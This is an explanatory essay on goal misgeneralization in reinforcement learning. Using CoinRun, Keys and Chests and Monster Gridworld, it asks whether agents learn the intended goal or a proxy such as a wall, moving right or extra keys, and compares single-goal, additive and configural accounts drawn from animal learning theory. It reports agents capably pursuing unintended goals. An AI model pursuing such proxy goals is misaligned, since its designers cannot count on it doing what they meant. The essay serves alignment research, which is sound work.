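# Whether a learned agent treats an object near a reward as part of the reward: proxy goals in visual reinforcement learning

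## How an agent is trained to find a coin, and why its goal stays ambiguous

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The reward the designer writes does not determine which goal the agent learns to pursue, because several goals may earn the same reward during training. A *proxy goal* is one that differs from the goal the designer meant (the *intended goal*), earns nearly the same reward in training, and earns less in some new situations. Much of the experimental work on proxy goals uses small video games, where the agent sees only the picture on the screen and the experimenter can move any object. The best-known case is CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to reach a coin that always stands beside a wall.

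### Learning from pixels

At each step of the game, the agent receives an *observation* (a small color image), chooses an *action* (roughly, a button press such as "right" or "jump") and receives a *reward*, a number that is usually zero. The agent's *policy*, or *actor*, turns an observation into an action. Its *value function*, or *critic*, estimates how much reward will follow from the current observation. Later reward counts for less. In the notation of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward *r* that arrives *k* steps from now is worth γ<sup>k</sup>*r*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In the CoinRun experiments, γ is 0.999.

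The CoinRun agents train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) published in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The current policy plays for a while. An action's *advantage* is positive if it led to more reward than the critic predicted and negative if it led to less. The update makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and it also corrects the critic's predictions. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one round (20 percent is a typical setting). The new policy then plays again.

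The PPO update uses only images, actions, rewards and the critic's predictions, none of which refers to a goal. It therefore treats two policies the same if they take the same actions on every training image.

The actor and the critic can also imply different goals. In the CoinRun agents they are two output heads on one shared network, but, as jbkjr and Langosco (2021) point out in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, the agent does not use the value estimate when it picks an action. The critic shapes the actor only during training. An agent may therefore run towards one thing while its critic assigns the highest value to another.

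### The game

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the far left and a single coin sits at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. A level ends when the character dies, when it takes the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image that scrolls to stay centered on the character, so it can judge how far the character has come only from the surroundings. A generator builds each level from a seed number, so the supply of levels is practically endless.

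Most of what follows about CoinRun comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The paper adapts a later version of the game from Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). The coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0. In training, the coin is always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. By the 2018 estimate, a very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps per level. With γ at 0.999, the coin's discounted value at the start of a level is therefore between 9.5 and 6.1, which gives the agent only a mild incentive to finish quickly.

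An agent can often reach the coin in CoinRun without seeing anything. Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy with masked observations in each Procgen game to measure the score possible without visual input. In CoinRun, this policy averaged 5. Since each level gives a reward of either 10 or 0, the policy must have reached the coin in about half of the levels.

Testing an agent on unseen levels, the usual check on learning, also does not show which goal it learned. In the 2018 study, the stronger of two network designs trained on 100 levels solved 99 percent of them but only 67 percent of new ones. When trained on an unlimited supply of levels, it solved 98 percent of new ones. This is good evidence that the agent with unlimited levels had not memorized particular ones, but every new level also had its coin at the far right, so the test could not show whether the agent was pursuing the coin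 or just heading right.

### Goal misgeneralization

Suppose the experimenter now moves the coin. Langosco and colleagues define *goal misgeneralization* as occurring when an agent in a changed environment earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, express this as two conditions on the intended reward *R* and some other reward *R′*. On the training levels, the agent's policy is close to optimal for both *R* and *R′*. On the test levels, it is still close to optimal for *R′* but no longer for *R*. In the game CoinRun, *R* rewards the agent when it first touches the coin, and *R′* rewards it when it first reaches the right-hand end. As long as the coin is at the right-hand end, the two rewards are identical.

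An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal is different from one that is merely incompetent. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference in *Goal Misgeneralization* with an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order and trained alongside an expert bot that always took the right order. When they flipped the agent's image upside down, its capabilities failed and it got stuck in one spot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed that bot around every obstacle and accumulated negative reward. Their definition also requires the agent to be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, in the sense that a little further training would be enough. The definition by Langosco and colleagues does not require this. By Shah, Varma and colleagues' standard, a CoinRun agent that left a coin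 behind because it could not manage a jump back to the left would not count as misdirected.

Langosco and colleagues tried to make "acting capably" measurable. They compare how probable the agent's path is under a mixture of goal-seekers, one for each possible goal, with how probable it is under a mixture of "devices", policies that react to what they observe without pursuing a goal. If the agent earns low reward but its path fits the goal-seekers better, that counts as goal misgeneralization. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with scripted paths. When the agent headed for the goal's former location, the probability that the path came from a goal-seeker was 0.9999. When it moved at random until it reached a memorized route, the probability was 0.07. The calculation needs a prior over possible goals and becomes intractable in bigger games, so for CoinRun they used a cruder criterion and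 counted an agent that died or got stuck as having failed in capability.

A badly written reward makes for a third kind of trouble. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, call it specification gaming, where a system exploits a poor choice of what to reward. The score is a handy way to tell which problem one has. An agent that games its reward scores high, to the designer's dismay, whereas an agent that has misgeneralized scores low on a reward that may need no correction at all. CoinRun's reward pays for the coin and for nothing else, so the fault does not lie there. (The two problems can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes.)

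"Goal" here describes behavior. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a model if it behaves as something good at pursuing that goal would, and they don't require the model to represent the goal internally or desire it. A model can therefore have several goals at once, all consistent with its behavior in training.

### Five goals, one training reward

For an agent that has learned to finish CoinRun levels, at least five goals are consistent with the training record:

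1. The coin. The agent goes to the coin wherever it is. This is the intended goal.
2. The wall. The agent goes to the wall and picks up the coin because it happens to stand there. Langosco and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, describing the target as "a tall, left-facing wall".
3. The coin and the wall as one object. The agent goes to a coin-beside-a-wall and to neither part without the other. Value that attaches only to a combination is *conjunctive*.
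4. The coin and the wall, each valued separately. Either one attracts the agent, and a spot that has both is worth the sum. Value of this kind is *additive*.
5. Moving right. The agent heads right no matter what stands there, which makes this a *directional proxy*.

Another possible goal is a *location proxy*, such as "the end of the level". In CoinRun, this is hard to distinguish from the second goal because the image scrolls with the character, which makes the wall the most obvious mark of the end. In a maze whose reward is always in the top-right corner, a location proxy is a separate candidate.

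All five agents earn the full reward of 10. The coin-seeker does so by definition. The wall-seeker reaches the coin because it is next to the wall. An agent that seeks the coin and wall as one combined object finds it at that same spot in every training level. An agent that values the two separately finds both in the same direction, and their total value is highest where they meet. An agent that only moves right reaches the coin because the level ends there. All five must cross the same pits and dodge the same enemies, so they also need the same skills.

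Seeking the wall and seeking the coin need not earn exactly the same reward. An agent that seeks the wall might jump over the coin, hit the wall and land on the coin three steps late. At γ = 0.999, this delay reduces its discounted reward by about 0.3 percent, a very weak signal compared with the difference between finishing a level and falling into a pit.

The critic's training is ambiguous in the same way. Just before the character touches the coin, the critic should predict a value close to 10. It can do this by attributing all 10 to the coin, all 10 to the wall, 5 to each, or 10 to the pair and nothing to either alone. Training determines the total but not how it is split. Levels where pursuing the proxy loses reward would settle the split. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these *distinguishing levels*, and the standard CoinRun training set has none.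 Which of the equally good solutions the critic learns therefore depends, as Shah and colleagues say of learning systems in general, on the model's inductive biases (its built-in tendencies to learn some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random numbers the network starts with.

### Telling the goals apart

A *separation test* addresses this ambiguity by placing the rewarded object away from the object it usually appears beside and recording where the agent goes. The approach dates from 2019, when Evan Hubinger proposed training an agent in mazes with a marker always at the exit, then moving the marker. That same year, Matthew Barnett proposed a maze where the agent earns reward only by opening chests. Keys would be scarce in training and plentiful in the test, to see whether the agent would keep gathering keys it didn't need. Langosco and colleagues later built on both ideas.

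The table shows what the agent would do under each candidate goal in four arrangements. These predictions assume that the agent starts in the middle of a level and that objects can be on either side of it. "No target" means that the level contains nothing the agent pursues.

| Candidate goal | Coin alone | Wall alone | Both together | Coin and wall apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Goes to the coin | No target | Goes to the pair | Goes to the coin |
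| Wall | No target | Goes to the wall | Goes to the pair | Goes to the wall |
| Coin and wall as one object | No target | No target | Goes to the pair | No target |
| Coin and wall valued separately | Goes to the coin | Goes to the wall | Goes to the pair | Goes to whichever is worth more, allowing for distance |
| Moving right | Moves right | Moves right | Moves right, and meets the pair only if it lies that way | Moves right |

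Experimenters use the test in the last column most, but it leaves several possible goals. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random and left the wall at the right-hand end, and their agent mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level. Three rows are consistent with this result. The agent could value the wall, moving right, or both the coin and the wall separately, with the wall worth more. Distinguishing the first two requires placing the wall on the left or letting the agent pass through it.

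It is easy to miss that an agent values the coin and the wall separately. Suppose the coin is worth 8 to the agent and the wall 2. When both are equally far away, the agent always goes to the coin, as would an agent that values only the coin. The wall's value shows only when the wall appears alone, or when the coin is so much farther away that its discounted value falls below the wall's.

The combined object in the third row is harder to test for. An agent with this goal has no target when the coin and wall are separated, but it must still press some button at every step, and nothing in its training determines which. It may wander, get stuck or drift right out of habit. An observer would be inclined to record this as a capability failure, particularly since a level without an end wall already looks unlike anything the agent trained on. A sensible control is to move the coin and wall together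 to an unfamiliar place in the same kind of level. If the agent finds the pair there but ignores each object by itself, the combined object is a serious candidate for its goal. If it cannot find the pair either, the test gives no evidence about its goal.

An agent can also collect the coin by accident. A CoinRun level ends as soon as the character touches the coin, so an agent that runs into it on the way elsewhere gets the same score as one that was seeking it. The share of coins collected therefore means little unless we know how many an agent that ignored coins would have touched.

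The same arrangements can test the critic if the experimenter records its estimate instead of the agent's movements. A estimate that stays high for a wall with no coin is evidence against both the coin and the combined object as the goal. If the estimate is moderate for the coin and the wall separately and highest for the two together, the natural interpretation is that each has its own value. The fifth goal can't be identified this way because a direction of movement isn't an object in the picture, so the experimenter has to watch where the agent goes.

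## The view that the agent learns one simpler goal in place of the reward

The training reward is consistent with both the coin and the wall as goals, so it does not determine which one the agent learns. According to Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues, the learner's inductive biases mostly determine this. The agent ends up pursuing whichever of the goals that fit the training levels is easier for this kind of network to learn. In its strict form, the view holds that the CoinRun agent has a single goal, which has replaced the coin.

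### When a proxy can win

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions necessary for an agent to misgeneralize its goal. The training levels must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, because an agent that sees too few levels tends to memorize sequences of button presses and then fail when a level changes. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not in the test. CoinRun meets both conditions because the obstacles vary across its training levels but the coin's position does not.

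An agent might still learn to seek the coin when both conditions are met. Almost every realistic task meets them, because it calls for varied training and offers some proxy. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mostly on whether the learner's biases favor the proxy, and they give two reasons why they might. The proxy may rely on features that are simpler or that suit the network better, and it may be *denser*, meaning that the agent gets feedback about it more often. They compare this to evolution, which selects for descendants but produced humans who care more about food and love. Food is easier to recognize than reproductive success, and people eat far more often than they have children.

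The best evidence that a bias, rather than chance, determines which goal an agent learns is that separately trained agents learn the same one. Langosco and colleagues got the same misgeneralization from several random seeds. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with another training algorithm and ten seeds, and their agents also ran to the end of the level. When they made the coin invisible, the agents earned almost the same reward, so the coin must have had very little effect on their behaviour. If training picked at random among the goals that fit, some agents should have learned to seek the coin. This consistency shows that the learner has a bias, but not that the bias is towards simplicity.

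### Counting networks

One argument for simplicity is that more networks produce simpler behavior. A network's behavior depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and many different settings produce the same behavior. Suppose a tiny network has three parameters with ten possible settings each, which makes 1,000 possible networks. A behavior that requires a particular value for one parameter appears in 100 of them, while a behavior that requires particular values for two appears in 10. Someone who picked networks at random until one worked would therefore find the first behavior ten times as often as the second.

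StefanHex and Julian_R (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, apply this reasoning to CoinRun. They compare "pick up coin and go to end of level" with "go to the end of the level" and suspect that the second takes fewer parameters to encode, so training is more likely to find it. But the agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, so they should have compared the second goal with "go to the coin", and it is far from obvious that a network needs more parameters to find a coin than to find a wall.

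Neural networks with random parameters tend to compute simple functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), which Langosco and colleagues cite, tested untrained networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and randomly chosen parameters. There are 2<sup>128</sup> ways to assign a yes or no to every possible input. Their probabilities differed by orders of magnitude, and the simple ones came up far more often. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) suggests that this is because complex functions typically impose more conditions on the parameters, so a smaller share of parameter settings produces them.

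However, training does not pick networks at random. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) measured how much this matters in small image classifiers. They estimated how well a typical network, among all those that fit the training images, would classify new images, and compared it with networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts parameters step by step to reduce error. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, the typical network of their basic design classified 28.5 percent of new digits correctly, and the trained networks averaged 58.7 percent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 percent. The gap generally shrank with more data, but gradient descent did better in every case.

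Having 100,000 levels doesn't establish that CoinRun is a case where counting explains more. A separation test uses levels unlike any in training, whereas the new digits came from the same source as the training digits.

Counting the possible solutions can even favor the rival view that the agent values both objects. If the critic already detects both, training fixes only the sum of their values, and only two of the possible splits give the whole sum to one object. A split picked at random would therefore almost always give some value to each. For the agent to value only one object, either the network must save parameters by not detecting the other, or training must favor one-sided splits for some other reason.

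### The order in which the agent learns

One such reason is speed. A commenter on *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggested thinking about "kinetics rather than energetics", meaning the order in which the agent learns things. The post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes how a feature that the network learns early can "screen off" others that would have served the same purpose.

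In CoinRun, this might happen as follows. At first, the agent presses buttons almost at random. Pressing right brings it closer to the coin in every level, almost regardless of what is on the screen (which is why the policy trained without vision succeeds), so PPO soon makes "right" more likely. The agent then learns to handle pits and enemies. By the time it finishes nearly every level, the critic's predictions are roughly accurate and the advantages are close to zero, so the agent gets almost no training signal for learning what a coin looks like, even though coins may be easy to recognize.

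If this is right, predicting which goal the agent will learn requires working through the training from the beginning, because comparing the finished networks is not enough. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* is mostly agnostic about how far this holds, and its commenters disagreed. One pointed to reinforcement learning papers in which different random seeds give quite different results, while another would have bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current designs.

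Experimenters can separate the effect of learning order from the effect of simplicity by changing which feature a network learns first. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd). The networks learned to report both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in their internal activity. When the networks learned the hard feature first, this gap narrowed but did not close. Part of the remaining gap arose because a network can represent a hard feature in more ways. When the researchers counted all of these, learning the hard feature first closed the gap.

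Order had a smaller effect in an experiment with agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one kind of object in a maze and then another. The agents kept the values they had learned in the first stage through the second, and new features gained less value when the agents already valued another feature. Even so, a model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well as one that included it. The experimenters imposed this order between tasks, whereas the screening-off in CoinRun would have to happen within a single task.

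Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so the simpler goal is usually also the one learned faster. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks learn the average of each class first, then how features vary together, and only later subtler statistics. It also raises the possibility that networks are really biased towards frequent patterns, which happen to be simple in natural data. CoinRun could not distinguish between these explanations, because moving right is a simple rule that also helps throughout the level, whereas the coin is on the screen only near the end.

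The tendency to learn simple things first also depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that, in simplified linear networks, ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first and then the others one by one, while a variant called spectral gradient descent learns them all at once. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that networks learned simpler mappings faster in most of the settings it compared. The exception was a residual network (a common design for images) trained on images with an optimizer called Adam. This setup closely resembles that of the CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues, which also use a residual network, images and Adam, though they learn from reward rather than labeled examples.

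"Simple" also has more than one meaning. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the literature uses several non-equivalent notions of simplicity, such as how rapidly a function oscillates and how much its output varies overall. Other candidates are the length of the shortest program and the size of the circuit. None of these measures directly determines whether a wall or a coin is the simpler goal.

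### More frequent feedback: keys and shields

Density, the other reason why a proxy may be easier to learn, is easier to study when the agent has several objects to collect. Langosco and colleagues built Keys and Chests, the maze that Matthew Barnett had proposed, by adapting a Procgen game. The agent picks up a key by touching it. When it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, the key disappears and the agent earns its reward. In training there are twice as many chests as keys, and in the test there are twice as many keys as chests. (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a later gridworld version.)

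Each key opens one chest. In training there are fewer keys than chests, so every key can lead to a reward, and an agent whose only goal is to open chests should still collect them all. In the test there are more keys than chests, and half of the keys are useless. The trained agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory, at the top right of the screen, while chests remained unopened.

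Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys partly because they are less sparse than the reward for chests. A key earns no reward itself, so the feedback for picking one up has to come through the critic. After a few successes, the critic's prediction rises whenever the agent picks up a key, because an opened chest usually follows, and this gives the pickup a positive advantage. Early in training, the agent picks up keys much more often than it opens chests, because it finds keys but fails to bring them to a chest. Once it is skilled, the two happen at similar rates, since opening a chest uses up a key. The sparsity explanation therefore applies mostly to early training, which makes it similar to the order-of-learning reply.

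Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld has a similar design. The agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. It gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it, unless it has a shield, in which case the shield and the monster both disappear. Each agent trained on episodes of one length (25, 100 or 200 steps), and the test episodes lasted 200 steps. During the first 25 steps, monsters are almost always present, so shields are useful. Later, the agent has often destroyed every monster, and shields no longer help.

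The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting many extra shields after the monsters were gone. Over the whole test, they gathered more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200-step episodes. The agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced stretches without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents. Once the monsters were gone, both of these groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

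The counting argument fits this case better than it fits CoinRun, because "collect shields and apples" is the intended rule ("collect shields while there are monsters, and collect apples") with a condition left off. But one goal does not seem to have replaced all the others, either here or in Keys and Chests. The agents with 25-step training still ate apples, and Shah and colleagues place their goal in the middle of a spectrum between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are present. The Keys and Chests agent still opened some chests.

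Keys and shields are better described as useful means that the agent kept pursuing after they stopped being useful. Langosco and colleagues call keys an instrumental goal. Pursuing them also counts as a proxy goal, but calling them means better explains how the behavior arises. The objects were nearly always useful in training, so the agent learned that they were useful but not when. The inventory episodes are the best sign that keys had become attractive in their own right, because the agent tried to reach a picture of a key, which cannot open a chest.

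A wall, by contrast, never helps the agent get a coin. The two experiments show that an agent can keep pursuing something that used to bring reward, but they are much weaker evidence that it will pursue something that was merely next to the reward.

### What the view predicts for a wall beside a coin

In its strict form, the view predicts that an agent learns to seek either the coin or the wall and ignores the other. If the agent seeks the wall and its critic has learned the same goal, the critic assigns the coin and wall together no more value than the wall alone. Likewise, if both have learned the coin as the goal, the critic assigns the pair no more value than the coin alone. A single agent that sought both objects would refute the view, but a group in which half the agents seek the coin and half seek the wall would not, because chance may lead different agents to learn different goals.

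Experiments on image classifiers give this prediction some support. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on pictures in which two features, such as color and shape, each predicted the correct label perfectly. One feature was always much easier to read from the network's internal activity than the other. Color was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The weaker feature was sometimes even harder to read than it had been before training. In other cases, an easy feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label more reliably. The suppressed features were still present, so it would be too strong to say that the networks ignored them.

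Hermann and Lampinen also found that the trained network favored the feature that was easier to decode from it before training. An experimenter could make the same measurement for the coin and the wall before training a CoinRun agent, and use it to predict which one the agent will learn to pursue. Without some such measurement, the view implies only that the agent will learn one of the two. Shah and colleagues concede that their account does not predict whether an agent will learn the intended goal.

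The agent reaches the coin and the wall at almost the same moment, so density doesn't favor either one as the learned goal. It does favor moving right, which brings the agent closer to its reward throughout the level. If the agent learns a single goal in CoinRun, the most likely one may therefore be moving right rather than reaching the coin or the wall.

Screening off also requires the network to learn to use one feature faster than the other. If it learns to use the coin and the wall equally fast, neither makes the other redundant, and both should gain value. Dorn et al. found some evidence of multiple goals in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, where agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals. The alignment researcher Alex Turner goes further, arguing that reward does not strictly rank goals at all.

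## Two views of a composite goal: separately valued parts or a single combined object

An agent whose goal involves both the coin and the wall may value each separately, or it may value only the combination, a coin beside a wall. Psychologists have long disagreed about the same question in animals. If a light and a tone always come on together before food, a rat may learn that each signals food, or it may learn about the pair as a single event. The theories on both sides are precise enough to assign numerical values to the coin and the wall.

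### How two features share one reward

The most influential theory of separate learning comes from Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a neutral cue, such as a tone, signals something important, such as food or a shock. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, give the theory's equation for how much the value of a cue changes in one trial:

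Δ*V* = αβ(λ − *V*<sub>total</sub>)

Here λ is the most value the reward can support, and *V*<sub>total</sub> is the summed value of all the cues present. The learning rate β depends on the reward, and α is the cue's *salience*, which sets how quickly the learner comes to use that cue compared with others equally tied to reward. The value of an absent cue does not change. Earlier theories compared the reward with the value of one cue at a time, so each cue gained value as if it were alone. Rescorla and Wagner compared the reward with the summed value of all the cues in a trial, so a cue can gain value only from reward that the others leave unpredicted.

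Suppose the reward is 1, β is 1, the coin has a salience of 0.1 and the wall 0.3, and both start with no value. In the first level the gap is 1, so the coin gains 0.1 and the wall 0.3. Their combined prediction is now 0.4, leaving a gap of 0.6, so in the second level the coin gains 0.06 and the wall 0.18. Each level closes 40 percent of the remaining gap. After ten levels less than 1 percent of the original gap is left, and the values settle at 0.25 for the coin and 0.75 for the wall. When all values start at zero, each feature's share of the final value equals its share of the total salience. A different β would change only how fast the values settle.

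A simple critic follows the same rule. Suppose it multiplies the strength *x* of each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Gradient descent on the squared prediction error then changes each weight in proportion to *x* times the gap, so the feature's contribution to the total changes in proportion to *x*² times the gap. Salience here is the square of how strongly the network represents the feature, and a feature with twice the strength takes four times the credit. Mondragón, Gray and colleagues (2014), in *SSCC TD*, describe a further link. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train critics, compares each prediction with the one a moment later instead of waiting for the final reward, and it reduces to Rescorla and Wagner's rule when every cue lasts a single time step. (Brown and Young also drew on the rule for their model of how agents' preferences form.)

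The example considers only the coin and the wall, but a CoinRun screen contains much else that the critic can use. With a discount factor of 0.999, the critic of an agent that reliably reaches the coin in 100 steps should estimate about 90 percent of the full reward at the start of the level. Features visible from the first step can therefore account for most of the estimate, and the coin and the wall mainly account for the last tenth. Early in training, when most attempts end in a pit, seeing the coin or the wall changes the prediction much more.

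### Overshadowing and blocking

The coin in the example would have reached a value of 1 by itself. It reaches only 0.25 beside the wall, although the same reward follows it every time. Psychologists call this *overshadowing*, in which a salient cue gains most of the value and a less salient one that predicts the reward just as well gains little.

Overshadowing makes additive value even harder to distinguish from a single goal. If the wall were 99 times as salient as the coin, the coin's learned value would end at 0.01, and no practical experiment would detect it. Even a coin worth 0.25 would rarely affect a choice, because after discounting it beats a wall worth 0.75 only if the wall is about 1,100 steps farther away, and a CoinRun level lasts at most 1,000 steps. The critic's value estimate for a coin without a wall is a better test than the agent's choices.

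In *blocking*, earlier learning about one cue limits learning about a second cue presented with it. Pearce and Bouton describe the classic demonstration, which Leon Kamin published in 1969. Rats first learned that one stimulus signaled a shock. Kamin then presented this stimulus together with a new one before the same shock, and the rats learned very little about the new one. The old stimulus already predicted the shock, so the gap between the expected and actual outcomes was close to zero.

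Partial blocking follows from the same arithmetic. If the agent first trains on ten levels that have a coin and no wall, the coin's value rises to 0.65. When a wall then appears beside every coin, only 0.35 is left to be divided between them. Three quarters of that goes to the wall, which ends at 0.26 instead of the 0.75 it would have reached without the earlier training. If the coin's value had already reached 1, the wall would have gained no value.

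This is a more exact form of the screening-off argument for a single goal, and it shows that the argument holds only if the agent nearly finishes learning one feature before it begins learning the other. If it starts learning the coin and the wall together, it learns the faster one more strongly but still learns the slower one to some extent.

Nicholas Mackintosh proposed a rival explanation of blocking in rats, in which animals stop paying attention to poor predictors, so a cue's salience falls when something else predicts the reward better. Pearce and Bouton cite evidence for both accounts and think blocking probably has several causes. A critic that learns by gradient descent certainly uses the shared gap, because its training method computes it. However, the example assumes that the network has one fixed feature for the coin and another for the wall, which may not be true.

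### When the whole differs from the sum

A learner that values a combination only by adding up the values of its parts cannot learn some tasks. Suppose an animal gets food after a light and food after a tone, but nothing when the two come together. If the learner values the light at 1 and the tone at 1, it will value the pair at 2, but the correct value is 0. Psychologists call this task *negative patterning*. Animals and people can both learn it, as *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* notes.

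Wagner and Rescorla proposed that two stimuli presented together create an extra cue, unique to that combination, whose value is learned by the same rule as any other cue's and added to the values of the separate stimuli. In negative patterning, the extra cue goes to −2 and cancels the two stimuli, which are worth 1 each. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* codes this kind of cue as 1 when both stimuli are present and 0 otherwise, like an interaction term in a regression, with the separate stimuli as the main effects.

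John Pearce's *configural* theory breaks with addition altogether. The animal learns a single value for the entire pattern it perceives. A new pattern borrows value from a familiar one according to their similarity, which is

*N*<sub>common</sub>² / (*N*<sub>1</sub> × *N*<sub>2</sub>)

where *N*<sub>1</sub> and *N*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of elements in the two patterns and *N*<sub>common</sub> is the number they share. Salience has no place of its own in this equation, and a more conspicuous stimulus counts for more by contributing more elements.

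Suppose the coin has one element and the wall has three, and the agent is trained only on the two together until the pair is worth 1. The coin's similarity to the pair is 1²/(1 × 4), or 0.25, and the wall's is 3²/(3 × 4), or 0.75. The additive rule produced the same values. Testing each object separately and finding 0.25 and 0.75 therefore can't show whether the agent stored two values or one. The strict version of the combined goal, in which neither object is worth anything alone, is the special case where value doesn't spread to similar patterns.

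The theories make different predictions if the training is reversed. Suppose an agent is rewarded for the coin alone and the wall alone, in separate levels, until each has a value of 1, and then sees them together for the first time. An additive learner should give the pair a value of 2. On Pearce's theory, the pair's value is a quarter of the coin's plus three quarters of the wall's, which makes 1. Experiments that tested animals on new combinations of familiar stimuli have given conflicting results. Pearce and Bouton list several that favor the configural account and several that favor the additive one.

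Other animal experiments tend to support Pearce. In the worked example, the coin is worth 0.1 after a single level, whether it appears with the wall or by itself, because the gap starts at 1 either way. The additive rule therefore predicts no overshadowing after one trial, but researchers have found it in animals. This would make sense if the animal learned about the pair and then responded less to one part because it looked different from the pair. In another experiment, pigeons got food after a stimulus A and after the combination BC, but not after ABC. By the additive rule, BC has more value than A, so the birds should find it easier to tell BC from ABC than to tell A from ABC. They found it harder, as expected if similarity matters, because BC is more like ABC than A is.

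In *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning and a comparison of associative models*, Brudan, Eisenbarth and Glautier (2025) report similar evidence from people. They asked students to predict how an imaginary creature would react to various foods, and analyzed data from 174 students. The students first learned that foods A and B each usually produced a certain reaction. One group then saw A and B together 16 times with no reaction, while another saw A alone 16 times with no reaction. Almost everyone stopped predicting the reaction. When A appeared alone against a new background, both groups predicted the reaction again, but the group that had seen the pair did so much more strongly. Under the simple additive rule, A should have lost its own value during the paired trials, but the students seem instead to have learned that the *pair* produced no reaction. The two models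 with configurations fitted the students' answers better than the simple rule, and Pearce's fitted best.

This evidence shows that a learner can store something about a combination even when the task never requires it. It also makes the combined object a serious possibility for a network trained on images, but it doesn't establish that one will do the same.

### How a network could detect a coin at the foot of a wall

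The networks in these agents consist of units that each take in signals from a small region, multiply them by weights, add them up and replace a negative result with zero. Suppose one unit outputs 1 when it detects a coin and another outputs 1 when it detects a wall. A unit in the next layer can take the coin signal from one spot and the wall signal from the spot just to its right, add them and subtract 1.5. With only a coin or only a wall, the result is −0.5, which becomes 0. With both, the result is 0.5, so this unit detects a coin at the foot of a wall.

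If the unit subtracts nothing, it outputs 1 for either object and 2 for both, which is additive. The two goals can therefore differ only in how much one unit subtracts. Because the network applies the same unit across the whole image, the unit would detect the pair wherever it appeared, but it would not respond to a coin at one end of the screen and a wall at the other.

In ordinary CoinRun training, such a unit would look just like a coin detector until someone moved the coin.

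An older algorithm builds such detectors explicitly. Jodogne and Piater (2011), in *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies*, gave a reinforcement learner an image classifier that starts with all images in one class. When images in the same class turn out to lead to different rewards, the algorithm looks for a small visual feature, such as a corner or a patch of texture, that splits them. If no single feature is informative enough, it tries combinations, as follows:

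1. It counts how often each pair of features occurs in the same images and keeps the pairs that pass a threshold.
2. For each such pair, it collects the distances between the two features and groups them into clusters, to find the distances that are typical.
3. For each cluster, it creates a *composite feature*, which counts as present when both features appear at about that distance.
4. It keeps at most one of the new composites, and only if that one helps to predict reward.

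A composite can become part of a larger composite. Jodogne and Piater tested the method on a simulated car that had to build up speed to climb a hill. The agent saw pictures of the ground below it and of a velocity gauge. The gauge showed the same features at every speed, so only the distance between the pointer and the digits indicated the speed. The algorithm selected 26 composite features, including one that responded to speeds near zero and another that responded to speeds around −2. Once the algorithm had refined its classes enough, its agent missed the goal less often than an agent that received position and speed directly, on a coarse grid.

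A coin that always stands right beside a wall would pass the first two steps easily. The algorithm would probably still not build the composite, because it combines features only when single features fail, and the coin, unlike the gauge, already predicts the reward by itself. A neural network has no such rule. Gradient descent adjusts all its units at once, so a unit that happens to respond to the combination will gain value along with the others, even if the combination isn't needed to predict the reward.

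### Adding the combination to the example

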